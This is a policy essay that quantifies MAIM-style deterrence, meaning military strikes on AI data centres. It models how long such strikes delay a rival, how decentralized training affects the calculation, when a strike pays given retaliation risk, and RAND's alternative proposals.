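It may seem odd that destroying 90 per cent of a country's computing would matter so little. The reason is growth. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cite a forecast that the world's AI computing will grow tenfold in two years. Suppose one country's stock grows at that rate and an attacker destroys nine tenths of it. If construction stays on schedule, the stock after t years, measured against the stock on the day of the strike, is

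10^(t/2) − 0.9

The stock returns to its old level in just under seven months. A model that needs ten times the old stock arrives less than a month late.

Construction might fall behind schedule. The simulation's author concedes that investors and insurers would avoid buildings that an enemy had just shown it could hit, and assumes a government that pays whatever it takes. That assumption favours the struck state, so a country with weaker finances would face a longer delay.

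The struck state could also pool its surviving chips. In the simulation, the government gives nine tenths of them to the leading company, which uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After an attack on the factories alone, the company can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

Pooling would leave fewer chips for the armed forces, an effect the simulation does not model. In the earlier example, a country has a million AI chips and loses nine in ten. If the government pooled 90 per cent of the survivors, 10,000 chips would be left for everyone else. That is enough for the base case for military chatbots and document readers, which needs roughly 250 to 2,500 chips, but not for the heaviest case, in which agents use about 83,000. A strike could therefore degrade staff work without hitting any military servers, if the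 government decided that the next model mattered more.

### What the software model does to the result

The most uncertain input is how fast software improves after a strike. A simpler model than the author's shows how much depends on it. Suppose a developer is about to train a model that needs all its chips when an attack leaves it with a share k, and no new chips arrive. It has to wait until better software makes up for the loss, which takes

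T = log₁₀(1/k) / (r × k^β)

years. Here r is the number of factors of ten by which software improved each year before the strike, and β measures how much research depends on chips. If β is 0, researchers work as fast as before. If β is 1, a developer with a tenth of the chips does research at a tenth of the speed.

The table sets k to one tenth and compares two rates of progress. The first, threefold a year, is an assumption meant to resemble recent years. For the second, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough guess of about six factors of ten in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

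| Dependence on chips (β) | Delay if software improves threefold a year | Delay if it improves a millionfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 years | 2 months |
| 0.25 | 3.7 years | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 6.6 years | 6 months |
| 1 | 21 years | 20 months |

The last column is a loose estimate, because the guess behind it describes a company going as fast as it can with its own chips intact. Even so, the two columns show a problem for MAIM. A strike delays the rival by years when software improves slowly, but in that case the rival is not about to pull far ahead of everyone else. Once AI has begun to speed up its own development, a strike looks most urgent but causes the shortest delay.

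An attacker could avoid this by striking before that point. According to the simulation's write-up, early strikes are the most effective, but governments would have the least evidence to justify them.

The author also assumes that a software improvement found on a small model works equally well on a large one. A company left with a tenth of its chips could test new ideas only on smaller models, and some of those ideas would presumably fail on larger ones, which would lengthen the delay. The struck state could shorten the delay by using published research and stolen methods.

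*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation. It argues that sabotage could slow AI but not permanently halt it, because better software, better chips and methods for training across many sites would eventually make big data centres unnecessary.

### Spreading training over many sites

Ordinary training is hard to spread across locations because the chips exchange results several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways around this. Large companies can link several of their own data centres, or volunteers can pool chips over the internet.

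Large companies are spreading training across several sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says that Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt sites, so that they could split a run needing ten gigawatts into ten blocks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates such a run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. An attacker who destroyed one of ten equal sites would remove a tenth of the computing. But gigawatt sites are easy to find, so spreading training across them adds targets without hiding any.

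Volunteer projects use much smaller sites. The largest with published results trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then calculated how much each weight had changed and sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 for its position. It added the rest to the next round's changes.

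Those 64 changes take 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send the whole block at 32 bits each. For the full model, a participant uploads about 2 gigabytes a round instead of 288, which takes 16 seconds on a one-gigabit connection. Sharing every 30 steps instead of every step brings the total reduction to about 4,400 times. Each participant also has to download the others' changes, so the traffic grows with the number of participants.

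Covenant-72B is about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's model, but 80.6 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 84.3. The participants used roughly half as much training text as Meta, whose model was by then more than two and a half years old.

The formula used earlier for language models, 6 × weights × tokens, puts the project in proportion.

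| Training run | Where | Computing (operations) | Frontier estimate divided by this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Psyche Consilience (40 billion) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (72 billion) | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion) | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 600 |
| Grok 4, the largest published estimate | Central | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

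*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports a still smaller experiment, which trained a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate graphics cards. On this evidence, volunteers could not replace a frontier cluster today.

Unlike volunteers, a government could requisition chips, lay its own fibre and make everyone run the same software. It could also use the methods volunteers had to invent to cope with unreliable partners. *Agora* (2026) points out that training in a single data centre relies on fast links, identical chips and hardware that rarely fails, and that even there Meta's Llama 3 run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Covenant-72B always had a few more participants than it needed so that it could quickly replace any that dropped out, which would also be useful for a network under attack.

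*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judges that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites of about 10,000. For smaller sites, the proposal relies on domestic authorities who can demand sales records and interview technicians, powers a hostile state would not have.

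Suppose a government kept each of its sites just below 10,000 H100s, and each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. One site would need about four years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Ten sites working together would need about five months if communication between them caused no delay, and somewhat longer in reality. An attacker would then have to find ten sites that it could easily miss.

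### When a strike pays

An attacker gains the benefit of the delay and risks retaliation. In its simplest form, a strike pays if

B(d) > p × s × H

B(d) is the benefit of a delay of d years, p is the chance that the victim retaliates, s is the share of its striking power that survives, and H is the harm its full force could do.

The units are arbitrary, so let H be 100, p be 50 per cent and each year of delay be worth 10.

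| Share of striking power that survives (s) | Expected harm | Delay needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 45 | 4.5 years |
| 0.6 | 30 | 3 years |
| 0.3 | 15 | 1.5 years |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 months |

With these numbers, a late strike that gains at most three years is worthwhile only if the victim loses at least 40 per cent of its striking power. Different numbers would move the threshold, but striking a state whose forces survive intact will always be less worthwhile than striking one whose forces stop working.

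A force's s depends on how much of its power comes from weapons that need central computing. The next table compares two hypothetical forces, one roughly like today's and one built around central computing. The table assumes that the attacker destroys the servers that host military services as well as the training clusters. If the attacker destroyed only the training clusters, s would be 1 for both forces on the first day.

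| Part of the force | Share that survives | Weight in a force like today's | Weight in a centralised force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons without AI | 100% | 70% | 20% |
| Weapons with AI on board or on forward nodes | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Weapons that need hosted services to find targets or coordinate | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall s | | 0.91 | 0.62 |

A strike on the first force has to gain about four and a half years to be worthwhile, and a strike on the second about three. Dependence on central computing matters in this example, but an army has to be heavily dependent before that gives a rival reason to attack. The weights in the example are guesses. A navy that could not coordinate its missiles without a hosted service might have an s well below 0.62 in the opening days.

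Nuclear weapons change the result much more. Suppose they could do 100 times the harm of the conventional force, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the victim uses them. Expected harm becomes 50s + 200, where s now covers only the conventional force. That is about 246 for the first force and 231 for the second, a difference of 6 per cent. Even if every conventional weapon stopped working, expected harm would still be 200.

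The chance of retaliation depends partly on policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture on theft, sabotage and coercion against AI a significant gap in strategy. It proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, and keep the detailed policy mostly classified while publishing a vaguer one. Sanctions might suit a sabotaged training run, but few planners would expect them to be the only response to a missile strike on American or Chinese soil.

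### Could AI itself lower s?

The strongest reason to doubt that nuclear forces would keep s high is that new technology might disable them, which has little to do with data centres. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command-and-control systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that states replace strategic weapons slowly. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI sped up science a great deal, an adversary might find a weakness long before a navy could build a replacement.

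Others expect nuclear forces to remain able to retaliate. In a summary of a podcast interview, Luisa Rodriguez reports her guests' view that a state could never be nearly certain a first strike would succeed, because it cannot test one against the actual target. They consider the networks that connect leaders to their weapons more vulnerable than bunkers, some of which lie 700 metres underground. Wildeford and Delaney think a state behind in AI could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to retaliate credibly.

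A wonder weapon creates a timing problem for MAIM. The state most likely to strike is the one falling behind, which won't have the weapon. It would be attacking a rival whose nuclear forces still work, to stop that rival from later disabling the striker's. If nuclear forces can survive advanced AI, the striker's own forces can too, so it has less to fear from the future it wants to prevent. Their survival would also keep s high and lower B(d).

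### A striker that fears permanent defeat

A state might accept heavy retaliation if it thought the alternative was worse. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts this first in his reconstruction of the case for MAIM: China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The benefit of a strike is then

B(d) = L × g

where L is the harm of permanent defeat and g is the fall in its probability that the delay brings about. If L is 1,000 units and expected retaliation is 246, the delay has to make permanent defeat about 25 percentage points less likely. If the attacker is sure that the reply will stay conventional, it needs only about 5 points. So the argument can succeed, but it needs the delay to change the final outcome as well as the date.

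The simulation's author expects a struck state to move its AI projects into hardened sites under military control and to treat the attacker as an immediate threat. The struck state would probably be less generous if it later won. The delay would still help an attacker that could use it to catch up or force a negotiation.

China has more reason to strike than the United States but less ability to do so. According to the simulation study, a Chinese strike is almost infeasible because China would have to hit more sites with shorter-range forces, and its own AI industry relies on chips from the supply chain it would be attacking. A proportionate American reply against Chinese data centres would then leave China further behind than it was before the strike.

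The attacker also has to know when to act. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the key assumption behind proposals of this kind is that states can spot some level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold and doubts that intelligence on a rival's project would ever be good enough to justify a war. An attack at the wrong moment reduces g, because the danger is either still years away or has already arrived.

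### A victim whose forces will age

The struck state might also reason that its AI will never again be as good, relative to its enemy's, as on the first day, because its models will go out of date. A commander who expects this has a reason to retaliate early.

Most weapons give little reason to retaliate quickly. If nobody retrained anything for a year and the weapons with onboard AI lost half their power, s would fall from 0.91 to 0.83 in the force like today's, because most of that force's power does not depend on AI. Retraining on a few dozen graphics cards could prevent much of that loss. The pressure is greater for cyber forces, whose tools become outdated fastest, and for any weapon that works only while its AI is ahead of the defender's. The first retaliation might therefore be a cyberattack within days, even if missile strikes came later.

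The victim would have a second reason to retaliate quickly. The attacker's laboratories would keep making progress while the victim's rebuilt, and damaging them would be the easiest way to restore the balance. A strike meant to prevent one side's monopoly could end with both sides' largest clusters destroyed. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence might welcome that outcome, but neither government would.

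### Dispersal and control

A state can make a strike less attractive by spreading its computing over many sites, which shortens d. This also makes a dangerous project harder to monitor or stop. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI want governments to be able to halt AI development. Among other measures, they propose gathering AI chips in a few declared data centres that inspectors can visit. They warn that the longer governments wait, the harder the hardware will be to track.

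The two aims conflict most if the dangerous models already exist. Barnett and colleagues note that authorities would then have to restrict inference as well as training, and inference needs far fewer chips in one place. A country that had spread out its hardware to survive missiles would have made inference much harder to restrict.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence under MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

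### Two alternatives from RAND

AGI Rideout, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, responds to the fear that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) will keep an overwhelming lead. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack gained little, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race to AGI. The first measure reduces d. The second reduces the harm the United States would suffer if a rival got ahead, and so its own temptation to strike first.

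Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather as much intelligence on those projects as possible, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and harden their societies against AI-enabled attacks. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it would depend on a standing threat to attack first.

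| Proposal | Effect on the calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A credible threat needs the rival's projects to stay visible and exposed, so that d is long | Late strikes gain little time, and the victim's forces still work |
| AGI Rideout | Shortens d and limits what a rival's lead could do | Does not stop a dangerous project |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Shortens d, and keeps p and s high | Depends on a gradual transition and on promises between rivals who don't trust each other |

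Much of the disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate. If he is right, B(d) is small at every point and a strike is never worthwhile. If an intelligence recursion takes off in months, his measures would leave the slower state with little except its existing weapons, though the delay table suggests that a strike at that stage would not gain it much time either.

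He also says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The simulation's estimate is several dozen targets, but dispersal would bring the true number closer to his. Resilient Equilibrium also calls for hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, and if China did the same, the intelligence the plan relies on would be much harder to get.
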